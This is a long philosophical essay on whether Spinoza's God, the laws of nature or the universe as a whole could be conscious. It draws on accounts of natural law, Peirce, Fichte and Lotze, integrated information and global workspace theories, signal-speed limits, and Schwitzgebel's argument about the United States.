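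Most of the evidence consists of analogies like this one, which prove little. Two things can both be independent of their surroundings without being the same thing. Spinoza's substance is extended as well as thinking, and the infinite intellect is a mode but not a local system of any kind. There is better evidence in E2p13s, where Spinoza says that a mind surpasses others when it can perceive many things at once and its body acts largely from itself. This sounds like a system whose contents are available to one another. Roelofs thinks the reconstruction is worth having even if it tells us nothing about what Spinoza himself thought. But the reconstruction assumes that Spinoza's ideas are experiences. Some of them must be, because some human ideas are painful and every human idea is also God's.

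### Whether God feels a toothache

When you have a toothache, your mind has an idea of a change in your body, and the idea is confused because you feel the result without knowing its causes. Spinoza compares such ideas to conclusions without premises (E2p28d). God has the premises too, so in relation to God the idea is true and not confused (E2p32, E2p36d).

In one respect God feels your toothache, since God, considered as making up your mind, has your ideas (E2p11c). But to say this is only to say that you have a toothache. The harder question is whether God, considered as infinite and having every other idea as well, also feels it.

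Roelofs's proposal implies that God feels the ache, along with every other pain and pleasure, because an ache that hurts must hurt in any whole to which it belongs. This is hard to reconcile with Spinoza's claim that God, considered as infinite, cannot feel sadness (E5p17), since Spinoza classes pain as a kind of sadness (E3p11s). Roelofs would have to say that the hurt can exist without the sadness, and Spinoza never suggests that it can.

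On Noorloos's account, God, considered as infinite, would not feel a toothache. Noorloos identifies what an experience is like with the confusion of the idea. In an adequate understanding of the same idea, which would represent the tooth, the nerve and how they interact, the felt quality "evaporates". Spinoza says something similar about people when he writes that a passion stops being a passion once we form a clear and distinct idea of it (E5p3). Noorloos compares our situation to looking at a tiny worm through a microscope. You see an image in the lens and take it for the worm itself. God knows both the worm and the microscope, can deduce the image from them, and is not subject to the illusion. Noorloos reports that Ursula Renz and Barnaby Hutchins go further and hold that human subjectivity as such is unavailable to God.

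But a dentist with a toothache may know exactly what is wrong with the nerve and still feel pain. Spinoza was aware of such cases. He notes that the sun looks about two hundred feet away even after we learn its true distance (E2p35s), and he says that the truth, as such, removes nothing positive in a false idea (E4p1). Noorloos could answer that the dentist has only added some general knowledge to an idea that is still confused. But God keeps the confused idea too. God has it together with the ideas of its causes, and Noorloos himself says that the idea, taken alone, is confused even in God's mind.

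The answer therefore depends on whether the hurt is something positive in the idea or only a lack of knowledge. Spinoza holds that error is a lack (E2p35). If hurting is like error, God's knowledge supplies what is missing and the hurt disappears. But you are just as ignorant of what your pancreas is doing, and you feel nothing there, so ignorance alone does not hurt. The hurt therefore seems to be something positive, and by E4p1 God's knowledge of its causes would not remove it. Spinoza's God would then feel your toothache while understanding all its causes and effects. Spinoza never draws this conclusion, and E5p17 suggests that he would have resisted it.

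## Whether laws are the kind of thing that can be conscious

Spinoza never asks whether a law of nature could feel anything, but anyone who takes God to be the totality of natural laws has to. There is a short argument that it could not. A conscious subject is a concrete thing that undergoes states, as a person undergoes a headache. Laws are not concrete things and undergo nothing, so they are not conscious.

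"Concrete" is the opposite of "abstract". A stone is concrete, while the number seven is abstract and so not the sort of thing that could be in pain. If "undergoes" meant "changes", the argument would also rule out the unchanging God of traditional theology, whom most believers take to be conscious. It is safer to require only that a subject has states of its own, and that there could be something it is like to be in them. Someone who thinks that a mind is only a bundle of experiences can accept this too, since experiences such as headaches are concrete.

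The premise about laws is harder to assess, because philosophers disagree about what a law is.

### Four accounts of the law of gravitation

According to Newton, any two bodies attract each other with a force *F* = *Gmm′*/*r*², where *m* and *m′* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The moon is about sixty times as far from the centre of the earth as a stone on a roof, so the earth gives it about 1/3,600 of the acceleration it gives the stone. In one second, the stone falls about 4.9 metres from rest, and the moon falls about 1.4 millimetres towards the earth from a straight path. Einstein's theory has replaced Newton's, but the difference does not affect the question here, which is what makes the formula a law and not just a true description of stones and moons.

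David Lewis held that Newton's formula for gravity is a law because it summarises the world unusually well. A list of every body's position at every moment would be very informative but endlessly long, while the statement "Things exist" is short but almost uninformative. Newton's formula, together with his laws of motion, is both short and very informative. Chen and Goldstein (2021) make a similar comparison using electromagnetism in *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time*. For Lewis, the laws are the axioms and theorems of whichever true system best balances simplicity and information.

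This offers a solution to a puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature*. No sphere of gold or uranium is a mile wide, but only the fact about uranium seems to be a law. The best system probably implies that fact, because a sphere of uranium that large would exceed the critical mass. The fact about gold would have to be an extra axiom, and it would add too little information to justify including it.

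If Lewis is right, the argument against conscious laws is very strong. On his view, the law of gravitation is a sentence, or the proposition a sentence expresses, and has no states of its own. It also depends on every fall that will ever happen, so the laws are settled only "at the end of the world", as *The metaphysics of laws* (2014) puts it. Some critics complain that Lewis makes laws depend on human standards of simplicity. If they are right, a conscious law's existence would depend partly on what people find simple, which is absurd.

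David Armstrong thought that a law had to be more than a summary of what bodies do, because a summary cannot explain why they all do it. He took laws to be relations between universals, which are features that many things can share, such as having a certain mass. On this account, having certain masses at a certain distance *necessitates* a certain force. (Armstrong designed the theory for laws of the form "all Fs are Gs", and laws about quantities need some adjustment.) The relation is a real part of the world and does not depend on what anyone finds simple. If universals exist wherever their instances do, the relation is not outside space, so it is less clear that the law is abstract.

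The relation between mass and force still undergoes nothing. It either holds or does not, and a stone's fall makes no difference to it. Lewis objected that calling the relation "necessitation" does not show that it can necessitate anything, just as being called "Armstrong" does not give a man mighty biceps. Likewise, we borrow the word "govern" from rulers, who have minds, but using it to describe the relation does not give the relation a mind.

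A third group of philosophers finds the explanation in the things themselves. A glass has a disposition to shatter when struck, and a body with mass has a disposition to attract other bodies. For Alexander Bird, laws "spring from within the properties", so nothing could have mass and fail to behave as the law describes. Nancy Cartwright appeals to powers for a different reason. If two bodies with mass are also electrically charged, the total force between them is not the *Gmm′*/*r*² of Newton's law of gravitation, so the law is false as a description of what happens. She thinks it is true as a statement of what masses have the power to do.

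This is close to Spinoza's definition of a law as what follows from the nature of a thing. The law is derivative, and it is no better a candidate for consciousness than the fragility of a glass, which is not a separate thing that might feel the blow. But the stone and the earth are concrete and undergo states, and the argument gives no reason to deny that they are conscious. It also gives no reason to deny that the universe is conscious if, as the philosopher Philip Goff holds, the laws describe the capacities of the universe as a whole.

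Tim Maudlin refuses to explain laws in terms of anything else. He counts them among the "fundamental entities in our ontology", the basic things that exist, and thinks they produce later states of the world from earlier ones. On this view, the stone is in the street now because the law acted on its position a second ago. According to *Laws of Physics* (2023), many physicists and philosophers feel that laws do more than describe, but find universals and dispositions foreign to scientific practice. Maudlin's account suits them, and it is probably what most people mean when they say that God is the laws of nature.

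The argument is weakest here, because a law that exists in its own right and produces things sounds much more like an agent than one that only summarizes events. Maudlin also separates laws from the things that obey them. He points out that either general relativity or a rival theory of gravitation could hold in an empty universe, so two universes could have different laws even though neither contains any matter. A law is therefore something in addition to matter, and one cannot dismiss the question by saying that only bodies are real.

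But a law of this kind acts without being acted on. The formula was the same before the stone fell as after, and Maudlin's account gives it no inner condition that might have been different. Chen and Goldstein also take laws as basic, but they think laws govern by limiting what is possible, not by producing anything. The actual history of the world has to be one of the histories that fit Newton's equations, just as it has to be one in which 2 + 3 = 5. They use this comparison to answer critics who find it mysterious that laws could govern without an agent to impose them. They also describe laws as basic *facts*, and a fact is not the sort of thing that has experiences, even when it is a fact about an experience, such as the fact that you have a toothache.

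So on the first three accounts laws are not conscious. On Maudlin's, the argument is less conclusive, because calling something a fundamental entity leaves open what it is like in itself. But nothing in its work as a law gives a reason to suppose that it feels anything. (A few philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen, deny that there are any laws. If they are right, someone who says that God is the laws has identified God with nothing.)

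### Other claims that sound similar

People who say that the laws of nature are conscious may mean that the thing that obeys the laws is conscious. This is true of some things. A person who falls off a roof obeys the law of gravitation exactly as a stone does, and the person is conscious. Perhaps the universe as a whole is conscious too. But neither claim implies that the laws themselves are conscious.

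They may also mean that the laws express a conscious being's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Foster as holding that laws need God. One argument for this view is that bodies everywhere attract each other by the same formula, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing made them do so, and a mind that decides what they will do could explain it. One can accept this without thinking that laws have minds. John Roberts observes that a nation's government does the governing, and its laws are only the content of that governing. Similarly, if God decreed the law of gravitation, the conscious being would be God, and the law would be what God decided.

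Chen and Goldstein's comparison with arithmetic weakens but does not remove the case for a lawgiver. Nobody has to enforce 2 + 3 = 5, so perhaps nobody has to enforce the law of gravitation either. But most philosophers think that gravity could have followed a different formula, while 2 + 3 could not have been 6, so it still makes sense to ask why this formula holds. A lawgiver provides an answer, but then we can ask why God preferred the inverse square. Spinoza avoids that further question by holding that the laws are necessary.

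Finally, there may be laws about consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that no physical description of a brain entails that its owner feels anything. He concludes that there must be psychophysical laws, as fundamental as the laws of physics, that link physical states to experiences. One such law might be that any system that processes information in a certain way has a certain experience. If such laws exist, consciousness has a place in the basic order of nature, but a law that links a brain state to pain does not itself feel pain.

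Some physicists look for the physical side of such a link. *Causal Set Quantum Gravity and the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2022) discusses a proposal by Marina Cortês, Lee Smolin and Clelia Verde, who describe time as a process that turns indefinite circumstances into definite ones. They expect to find the physical correlates of consciousness in physics of this sort. *Condensed Past, Thick Present* (2026) builds on Smolin and Cortês's work to look for precursors of consciousness in quantum events. These proposals are about which events go with experience. Events are much better candidates than laws because they happen at particular times and places.

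### Peirce's habits

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce makes the best case for conscious laws in *The Architecture of Theories* (1891). He begins by demanding an explanation for laws, a demand Spinoza would have approved of. If a coin lands sometimes heads and sometimes tails, we need no special explanation, but if it lands heads every time, we want to know why. A law is like the coin that always lands heads, so Peirce concludes that "Law is *par excellence* the thing that wants a reason."

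Spinoza finds the reason for laws in God's eternal nature. Peirce thinks that only a history can provide it. He says that laws must have evolved, and that if they did, they are not perfectly exact. The attraction between bodies would depart from the inverse square of their distance, but by too little to measure. He also hoped that a natural history of laws would help physicists to guess well. They might use it to judge, for instance, whether it was worth testing the idea that atoms attract each other by the inverse seventh power of their distance.

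Peirce connects this to the mind through habit. When one feeling has followed another, he says, it becomes more likely to do so again. This mental law only makes things more likely, and a mind that followed it exactly could not form new habits. A physical law, by contrast, seems to require an exact result every time. Peirce suggests that physical laws are mental habits that have grown so old they hardly vary, and that matter is "effete mind", or mind that has lost its vigour.

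Peirce reaches this view by eliminating two others. Materialists derive the mental law from physical ones. Peirce rejects this because they have to suppose that a certain kind of mechanism feels, with no reason why it should. The second view, which is close to Spinoza's treatment of thought and extension, is that the two kinds of law are independent and equally basic. Peirce rejects it because it assumes more basic principles than necessary. That leaves the view that mind came first. In his account, there was "a chaos of unpersonalised feeling" in the infinitely distant past, without connection or order. A slight tendency to form habits appeared in it by chance, grew because it could strengthen itself, and in time produced space, matter and gravitation.

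In 1892 Peirce went further, arguing that a general idea accompanies every regularity among chance events, and that every general idea has something of the unified, living feeling of a person. He inferred that people in close sympathy should also form a larger personality, and thought this might be testable. Gravitation is about as general a regularity as there is, so if Peirce is right, there may be something it is like to be whatever gravitates.

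However, Peirce's theory also implies that this feeling must be extremely faint. He held that feeling exists in proportion to chance and grows stronger when habits break down. He thought feeling is most obvious in nerves because their chemistry is so unstable that a tiny irregularity can have large effects. A falling stone has almost no spontaneity left, so it would feel almost nothing. He expected mind to have "crystallised" altogether in the infinitely distant future, when the world is perfectly lawful. So nature feels less as it becomes more lawful, which is the opposite of what someone who worships the laws as a conscious God would want. The feeling also belongs to whatever has the habit rather than to the habit itself, just as consciousness belongs to the person who absently bites their nails and not to the nail-biting.

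Habits may not need a mind at all. A stream wears a bed and then keeps to it, and a coat keeps its folds. Peirce knew such examples and worked out a molecular explanation of habit in living tissue. He admitted that one could use it to argue that habit is not a basic principle of the universe, but replied that any such mechanism already assumes that similar things behave in similar ways, which is itself a kind of habit. That may be so, but it shows only that regularity is basic. To show that the regularity is mental, he still needs his objection to materialism, which is that it is unreasonable to accept without explanation that some mechanisms feel. His own starting point is open to a similar objection, because he does not explain why there was feeling in the original chaos.

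### Laws that change or learn

Some physicists have taken up the idea that laws have a history, but not the idea that feeling is involved. In *Precedence and freedom in quantum physics*, Lee Smolin (2012) proposed that a quantum system follows no law except precedent. When someone measures it, the result is a random draw from the results of all earlier measurements of the same kind on the same kind of system. If 700 out of 1,000 earlier measurements came out "up", the next has a 70 per cent chance of coming out "up". After enough cases, the percentages are so stable that they look like a timeless law. A new kind of system has no precedents, so new laws can appear as the universe develops.

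This affects the category argument, because it was easier to say that laws undergo nothing when everyone took them to be eternal. But change alone doesn't make a law a subject. Chen and Goldstein accept that different laws could hold in different cosmic epochs, but this would be like a railway timetable that lists different trains on Sundays, where nothing happens to the timetable itself when Sunday comes. *Temporal naturalism* (2013) contains the more radical idea that the distinction between laws and states breaks down for the universe as a whole. If the law of gravitation is part of the universe's state, it is no longer something abstract that stands apart from events. But the state belongs to the universe, so it is the universe that might be conscious, not the law.

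Alexander, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *The Autodidactic Universe*, go further and suggest that the universe *learns* its laws. They want to know why these laws hold when many others seem mathematically possible. Natural selection could explain this if many universes competed, but they want an explanation that works for a single universe.

In their technical argument, Alexander and colleagues use matrices, which are grids of numbers. In an artificial neural network, matrices turn the values in one layer into the values in the next, and the network learns by adjusting the matrices. Matrices can also represent the fields in a physical theory. Alexander and colleagues match each solution of the physical theory to a run of a neural network. The theories they can represent this way include general relativity, and so gravitation. They propose that if the network learns without a teacher,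 we can say the same of the physical system.

They call this a correspondence, not an equivalence, partly because the physical theories emerge only when the matrices become infinitely large, and nobody has defined what their neural networks would be in that case. They describe their results as "tiny, baby steps" and accept that if the laws are still changing, the change is too slow for anyone to have noticed.

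Whether a universe that learned its laws would be conscious depends partly on what learning is. For Alexander and colleagues, a system learns when it alters its own processes to make better use of the energy flowing through or near it, usually in order to keep existing. To do this it needs what they call a "consequencer", which stores information from the past in a form that has an unusually large influence on the future. Their examples include a gene, a bit in a computer and the feedback loop in a thermostat. They point out that a species of moth can learn, by natural selection, to have black wings on black trees, although no moth knows what colour its wings are.

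Learning in this sense doesn't require experience. Hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat feels warm, and information accumulated in genes through natural selection long before there were brains. Panpsychists may think that a thermostat has some experience, but they would say the same of a brick, so the experience wouldn't depend on learning. Alexander and colleagues also describe learning that is much more like thought. They say that a consequencer could be called an imagination, since it helps a system anticipate new situations, and that a system might come to represent itself. This would bring a learning universe closer to having access consciousness, and perhaps self-consciousness, but it would not show that there is anything it is like to be that universe.

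Another argument starts from the correspondence with neural networks. If some neural network were conscious, and consciousness depended only on mathematical structure, then a physical system with the same structure would be conscious too. Both conditions are controversial. Even if they hold, a correspondence that covers only part of the structure might leave out whatever matters for consciousness.

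If the universe learned the inverse-square law, the universe would be the learner. The law would not be conscious, just as French is not conscious when a child learns it. The learner might even be only part of the universe. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) describes a cosmos that has come to contain brains, cultures and machines that model their surroundings. On that account, the universe learns about itself only in the sense that parts of it do.

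### God as the laws, or as what has them

If God is the laws of nature, as on Curley's nomological reading, then God is almost certainly not conscious. What sort of being God is also depends on which account of laws is right. If Lewis is right, laws are summaries of what happens, and the law of gravitation holds because stones, moons and everything else fall as they do, rather than the other way round. God would then depend on the world, which reverses Spinoza's order of dependence. Barry Loewer, replying to a similar complaint from Maudlin, argues that a summary can still explain particular events *scientifically*, even though those events make it true. That may preserve the role of laws in physics, but God would still depend on the world.

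Armstrong's relations and Maudlin's basic laws do come before the events they govern, and in that respect they fit Spinoza's God better. But Spinoza thought that nothing could have been otherwise, and neither account makes the laws necessary. The powers account does make them necessary, but it also makes them depend on the things that have the powers. Someone who accepts it therefore has a reason to identify God with those things, or with one thing that has all the powers, rather than with the laws.

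That one thing would be Spinoza's substance, and the argument against conscious laws does not apply to it. If the falling stone and your toothache are both states of God, then God is the sort of thing that can have experiences. It doesn't follow that God has any experiences beyond those of people and other animals, since a stone also has states and perhaps feels nothing.

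## Whether consciousness needs an outside world or a brain-like structure

Every mind we know of lives among other things, but nothing exists outside the universe, whether we call it God, Nature or the cosmos. The universe also does not seem to work like a brain. Either difference might prevent the universe from being conscious, even if it is otherwise the right kind of thing to have experiences.

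### Fichte's argument from limits

In 1798 the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte published a short essay, *On the Ground of Our Faith in a Divine Government of the World*. *Religion and Politics as a Problem in Fichte* explains that in this essay he conceived of God as a moral world order. Roughly, he believed that the world is ordered so that no good action is ever wasted, and that this active order is God. He saw no reason to suppose that a person had set it up. He lost his chair at Jena the next year in a quarrel over atheism that had more to do with politics and personal conflicts than with the essay.

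Many believers would reply that the order must at least be conscious. Fichte's argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. We get our idea of consciousness from our own case.
2. In our own case, being conscious involves distinguishing ourselves from something else, which limits us.
3. So anyone who calls God conscious makes God limited.
4. A limited being is not God.

Fichte says that believers who call God conscious have only made a copy of themselves in thought. This resembles Spinoza's joke that a triangle would think God is triangular, but Fichte applies the point to consciousness itself, whereas Spinoza was willing to say that God thinks.

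The argument depends on the second step, which Fichte took from his own philosophy. He held that I can be aware of myself as "I" only by contrast with something that is not me, such as a door that resists when I push it. This is plausible for self-consciousness but much less plausible for experience in general, since a newborn baby can presumably be in pain without distinguishing itself from anything.

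Fichte later weakened the conclusion. Defending himself against the charge of atheism in 1799, he wrote that he had denied God only the limited kind of consciousness that we can comprehend. Apart from those limits, he said, God is nothing but consciousness, though nobody can form a concept of what that is like. This version of the argument shows that we could not understand God's consciousness, but not whether God is conscious.

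Hermann Lotze, another German philosopher, replied to arguments of this kind in *Microcosmus* (1856–1864). According to Merz (1906), Lotze agreed that finite beings have to oppose themselves to other things as they develop, but denied that this opposition is what makes them persons. He thought a person is a being that refers its past experiences to the unity of its own consciousness. In his view, finite minds need something outside themselves to become conscious because each has a particular place in the order of things and depends on what surrounds it. An infinite mind has no such place, so it would not need anything outside itself to become conscious.

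Lotze then turned the argument around, claiming that only an infinite being could be a complete person. In a passage that Merz quotes, he observes that our emotions and passions often come from a part of ourselves that we do not understand, and he takes this as evidence of how incomplete we are as persons. Only an infinite being would understand the origin of everything in itself. His argument assumes that understanding oneself makes one more of a person, which Spinoza might have accepted. But Lotze's infinite person also looks back over the phases of its life, and Spinoza's God, considered as eternal, has no past to look back on.

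### A mind that only dreams

The neuroscientists Tononi and Koch (2014) point out in *Consciousness* that a dreaming person can be motionless and unresponsive but vividly conscious of an imaginary place. So experience does not need an outside stimulus while it is happening.

Fichte could answer that a dream still contains a self and something else, as when you dream that you are running from a dog. But your mind produces both the dog and the running, so a single mind can contain the contrast that Fichte requires. A being that includes everything could draw the same contrast between its own states. Fichte might add that this works only because the dreamer is deceived, and that God could not be deceived. But a lucid dreamer knows that the dog is imaginary and still sees it.

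A better reply is that every dreamer we know of has also been awake. People born blind seem to dream mostly of sounds, smells and touch, which suggests that we make dreams from what we have taken in through the senses. The proper test is therefore a mind that has only ever dreamed. Lotze's view makes such a mind conceivable, because the light that enters your eye only prompts your brain or mind to produce an experience of red, and in principle something inside could prompt it instead. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also allows that a lone brain in an otherwise empty universe might have experiences if it had the right structure.

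If a lone brain could have experiences, then having nothing outside it would not prevent the universe from having them too. It might still prevent the universe from being conscious in a narrower sense, such as the one Toth finds in Spinoza, which involves taking one's ideas to represent outside things. But a lone brain is a plausible subject of experience only because it is a brain, and the universe as a whole may have nothing like a brain's structure.

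### Integrated information theory

Tononi developed integrated information theory to identify which structures are conscious. He and Koch begin with features of experience that they consider self-evident and ask what a physical system must be like to have them. One feature is unity. When you see the word HONEYMOON, you experience the whole word, not HONEY and MOON separately. They infer that a conscious system must affect itself as a whole, in a way that its parts would not if they were independent.

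They measure this with a quantity called Φ (phi). To calculate it, you work out how the present state of the system's parts constrains what the system could have been doing just before and what it could do next. Then you imagine cutting the system in two at the place where a cut makes the least difference. Φ is how much that cut changes the result. If it changes nothing, Φ is zero, and the system is only a collection of parts.

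The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, but people who lose most of it do not report being any less conscious. The theory would explain this by the cerebellum's low Φ. Its cells form small modules that work largely independently of each other, while the areas of the cerebral cortex interact constantly. The theory also implies that a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory has a tiny amount of experience, but a heap of sand has none, however large.

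Many overlapping systems have a Φ above zero. Your brain does, and so does your brain together with the brain of someone you are talking to. Tononi and Koch therefore add an exclusion rule, under which only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious. Two people in conversation affect each other far less than the parts of each brain do, so there are two minds and no third mind made up of both. In one of their simulated examples, five small groups of elements each have a Φ of 0.19 and the whole system has a Φ of 0.03, so only the five groups count as conscious. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) restates the rule to mean that each element can belong to only one conscious system at a time.

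This rule gives a short argument against a conscious universe. The universe includes the neurons in your brain. If the universe were conscious, those neurons would belong to its mind and could not also belong to yours. You are conscious, so the universe is not. The argument needs only one conscious human being. The rule does allow for consciousness in the rest of the universe, outside all the conscious brains, but that remainder is neither the universe nor Spinoza's God.

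The rule also conflicts with Spinoza's view that your mind contains other minds and is part of God's infinite intellect.

Tononi and Koch give two main reasons for the rule. The first is that experience is single, since you do not find a second, larger experience on top of your own. But if your neurons also belonged to a larger mind, the larger experience would be that mind's and not yours, so you would not expect to find it. The second is that counting overlapping systems would count the same causes more than once. Their own comparison of consciousness with mass suggests an answer. A stone and the earth that includes it both have mass, and we avoid counting the stone twice by not adding its mass to the earth's.

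Schwitzgebel describes an odder consequence of the exclusion rule. If a country held an enormous election with so many questions on the ballot that the country integrated more information than any single brain, all the voters would lose consciousness, though they would go on talking and behaving as before. This would have to happen at an exact point, so one more postal vote could cause the loss of consciousness.

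Tononi and Koch accept a case much like this one. They say that if a device linked two brains tightly enough, a single "über-mind" would replace the two separate minds. They also predict that if the connection between the two halves of a brain gradually weakened, one mind would suddenly become two. Patients who have had that connection cut do seem in some ways to have two minds. This is evidence that minds can divide, but it does not show that the halves had no minds of their own before the operation, as the exclusion rule implies.

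The argument against a conscious universe therefore depends on a rule with rather weak support. But even without the rule, Φ for the whole universe would be zero if two parts of it never affect each other. Φ is measured at the cut that makes the least difference, and a cut between those parts would change nothing.

### The global workspace

The main rival to integrated information theory is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, most of them unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all these processes, so that you can talk about it, remember it and act on it. In Block's example of the pneumatic drill, the broadcast would happen at noon, when you finally notice the noise. Neuroscientists usually test a version called global neuronal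 workspace theory, in which the broadcast begins with a sudden amplification called "ignition" and relies heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

The universe as a whole does not seem to have a workspace like this, so if consciousness requires one, the universe is not conscious. No common store receives information from everywhere, and nothing uses that information to control what the whole universe does next. A star broadcasts only in the sense that its light spreads in every direction.

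However, *Illuminating consciousness* classifies the workspace theory as primarily a theory of access consciousness. The theory explains how information becomes available for report, but explains less about why this should feel like anything. So a universe without a workspace would lack access consciousness, but someone who separates experience from access could still believe it has experiences. Integrated information theory is a theory of experience itself, so on that theory a Φ of zero would mean the universe has no experiences.

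### How far a signal can travel in one thought

Both theories require the parts of a conscious system to affect each other, which takes time. Tononi and Koch suggest that a human experience lasts about a tenth of a second. In the neuronal workspace theory, ignition comes about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after you see something. Sendall (2025), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, argues more generally that if a theory requires signals in a unified mind to go out and come back within a certain time, that time limits how large the mind can be.

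Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, and nothing travels faster. In half a second, a signal can go 75,000 kilometres, about six times the diameter of the earth, and return. In a tenth of a second, it can go 15,000 kilometres, a little more than one earth diameter, and return. Sendall likewise puts the limit between 10,000 and 100,000 kilometres. A mind that worked at our speed could not include the moon, since a signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back.

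The nearest star beyond the sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a signal takes about eight and a half years to travel there and back. That is more than 500 million times as long as half a second. Quantum entanglement, which correlates distant particles, does not shorten this time, because nobody can use it to send a signal.

One reply is that a cosmic mind could be very slow. Schwitzgebel imagines planet-sized aliens whose thoughts take hours to cross their brains, and argues that a materialist has no good reason to call them unconscious if they otherwise behave as we do. This seems right, since half a second is special only because our brains work at that speed. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. If each moment of its experience required a signal to cross the galaxy and come back, the moment would last 200,000 years. The galaxy would have had about 65,000 such moments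 in the roughly 13 billion years since it formed, which is as many as a person who has two a second would have in about nine hours.

Thinking slowly also does not help when regions can never exchange signals. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a signal that leaves here today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light years away. We can still see many of these galaxies by light that left them long ago, but we can no longer affect them. Sendall treats the return time across such a boundary as infinite, so no mind that needs two-way signals can include both sides. On this view, the universe as a whole could not be conscious, though a galaxy might be.

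Sendall presents this as a constraint on certain theories of consciousness, not as a fact about consciousness itself. Spinoza does not hold that signals unify God's mind, and because of the attribute barrier he cannot explain a division between ideas by a distance between bodies. But by his parallelism, if two regions never affect each other, God's ideas of them never affect each other either. Spinoza told Tschirnhaus that ideas of one thing under different attributes make up many minds because they have no connection with each other. By the same reasoning, God's ideas of these regions would seem to belong to separate minds.

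Spinoza could reply that these regions are still connected through common causes, since cosmologists think that everything we can see was once packed closely together. He could contrast them with things conceived under different attributes, which have no causal connection. Common causes would be enough for his infinite intellect, but not for integrated information theory, which requires the parts to affect each other now.

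### The United States and the cosmos

Schwitzgebel addresses materialists, who believe that we are conscious because of how our matter is organised. Most of them think that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens would be too, even without neurons. Schwitzgebel describes two such species. The "supersquids" have brains spread over a thousand detachable limbs that communicate by light. The "antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. Both species hold conversations and appreciate art. Anyone who accepts that they are conscious can no longer object that a conscious being must be in one piece or cannot have other living things as its parts.

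Schwitzgebel argues that the United States has the features that materialists usually consider important in a brain. One is the amount of information its parts exchange. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If 1/300 of what those cells receive comes from other people's actions, that also makes 10¹⁴ connections. The country also responds to its surroundings, for instance by going to war or watching for asteroids, and monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau. He thinks it does all this at least as intelligently as a small mammal, so a materialist who accepts that rabbits are conscious should probably accept that the United States is too.

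In reply to Schwitzgebel, David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that a group may be conscious only if its abilities come mainly from how its members interact, and that most of what the United States can do comes from the intelligence of its individual people. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also come mostly from one part of its brain, which passes the result to the rest. François Kammerer's paper *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) proposes a different principle that would exclude the United States. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that this principle seems ad hoc and may not exclude the groups that actually exist.

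This is a good argument against dismissing group minds because they sound absurd. Schwitzgebel is not sure it proves that the United States is conscious. He says it may instead be a reason for materialists to find better criteria, or a reason to distrust theories that try to cover every possible mind.

Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States does not extend easily to the cosmos. The universe contains all the information exchange in the United States, but so does the United States together with a distant galaxy, and adding the galaxy does not make a larger mind. Schwitzgebel notes that the United States does many things as a unit, unlike the combination of the United States, Germany and South Africa. He suspects that humanity as a whole may be more like that combination. If humanity does not act enough like one thing to be conscious, the universe is a much worse candidate for consciousness.

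The universe also cannot respond to its surroundings, because it has none. This is a materialist form of Fichte's objection. Dreaming answers it only in part, because a dreamer is conscious without responding to the room but still has a brain whose activity is coordinated in complex ways. Some parts of the universe monitor other parts, as astronomers do, but what they learn does not guide the behaviour of the whole. So by ordinary materialist standards the universe is probably not conscious, and this conclusion does not depend on integrated information theory or on the exact speed of thought.

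### How well supported the theories are

Integrated information theory has some evidence in its favour. Researchers have sent magnetic pulses into people's brains and recorded the electrical response. When people are conscious, the response is widespread and complex. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it becomes local or repetitive. By 2014, according to Tononi and Koch, a measure of this complexity had fallen with the loss of consciousness in every individual tested. This supports a link between consciousness and integration but doesn't settle the theory's claim that the two are identical.

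*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the largest direct test of the two theories. In this adversarial collaboration, supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

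The two theories made different predictions about where the brain holds what a person sees, how long it keeps it there, and which areas synchronise. For the location, integrated information theory, combined with its supporters' view of the brain, predicts a region at the back of the cortex, while the workspace theory predicts the prefrontal cortex.

- **Content:** Using the implanted electrodes, the researchers could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy from the back of the brain and about 70 per cent from the prefrontal cortex, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But the prefrontal cortex contained almost no information about which way a face was pointing, although participants could see this perfectly well.
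- **Duration:** Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 showed activity that lasted as long as the picture did, as integrated information theory predicted. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this.
- **Synchronisation:** Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronisation between areas at the back of the brain, and the researchers did not find it. The measure they had chosen in advance did not support the workspace theory either, though a second, exploratory one did find brief links with the prefrontal cortex.

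The missing second burst is the more serious of these failures. The same prefrontal areas responded strongly when the pictures appeared, and electrodes elsewhere picked up responses when the pictures vanished, so the equipment was sensitive enough. The missing synchronisation is easier to explain, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, although supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

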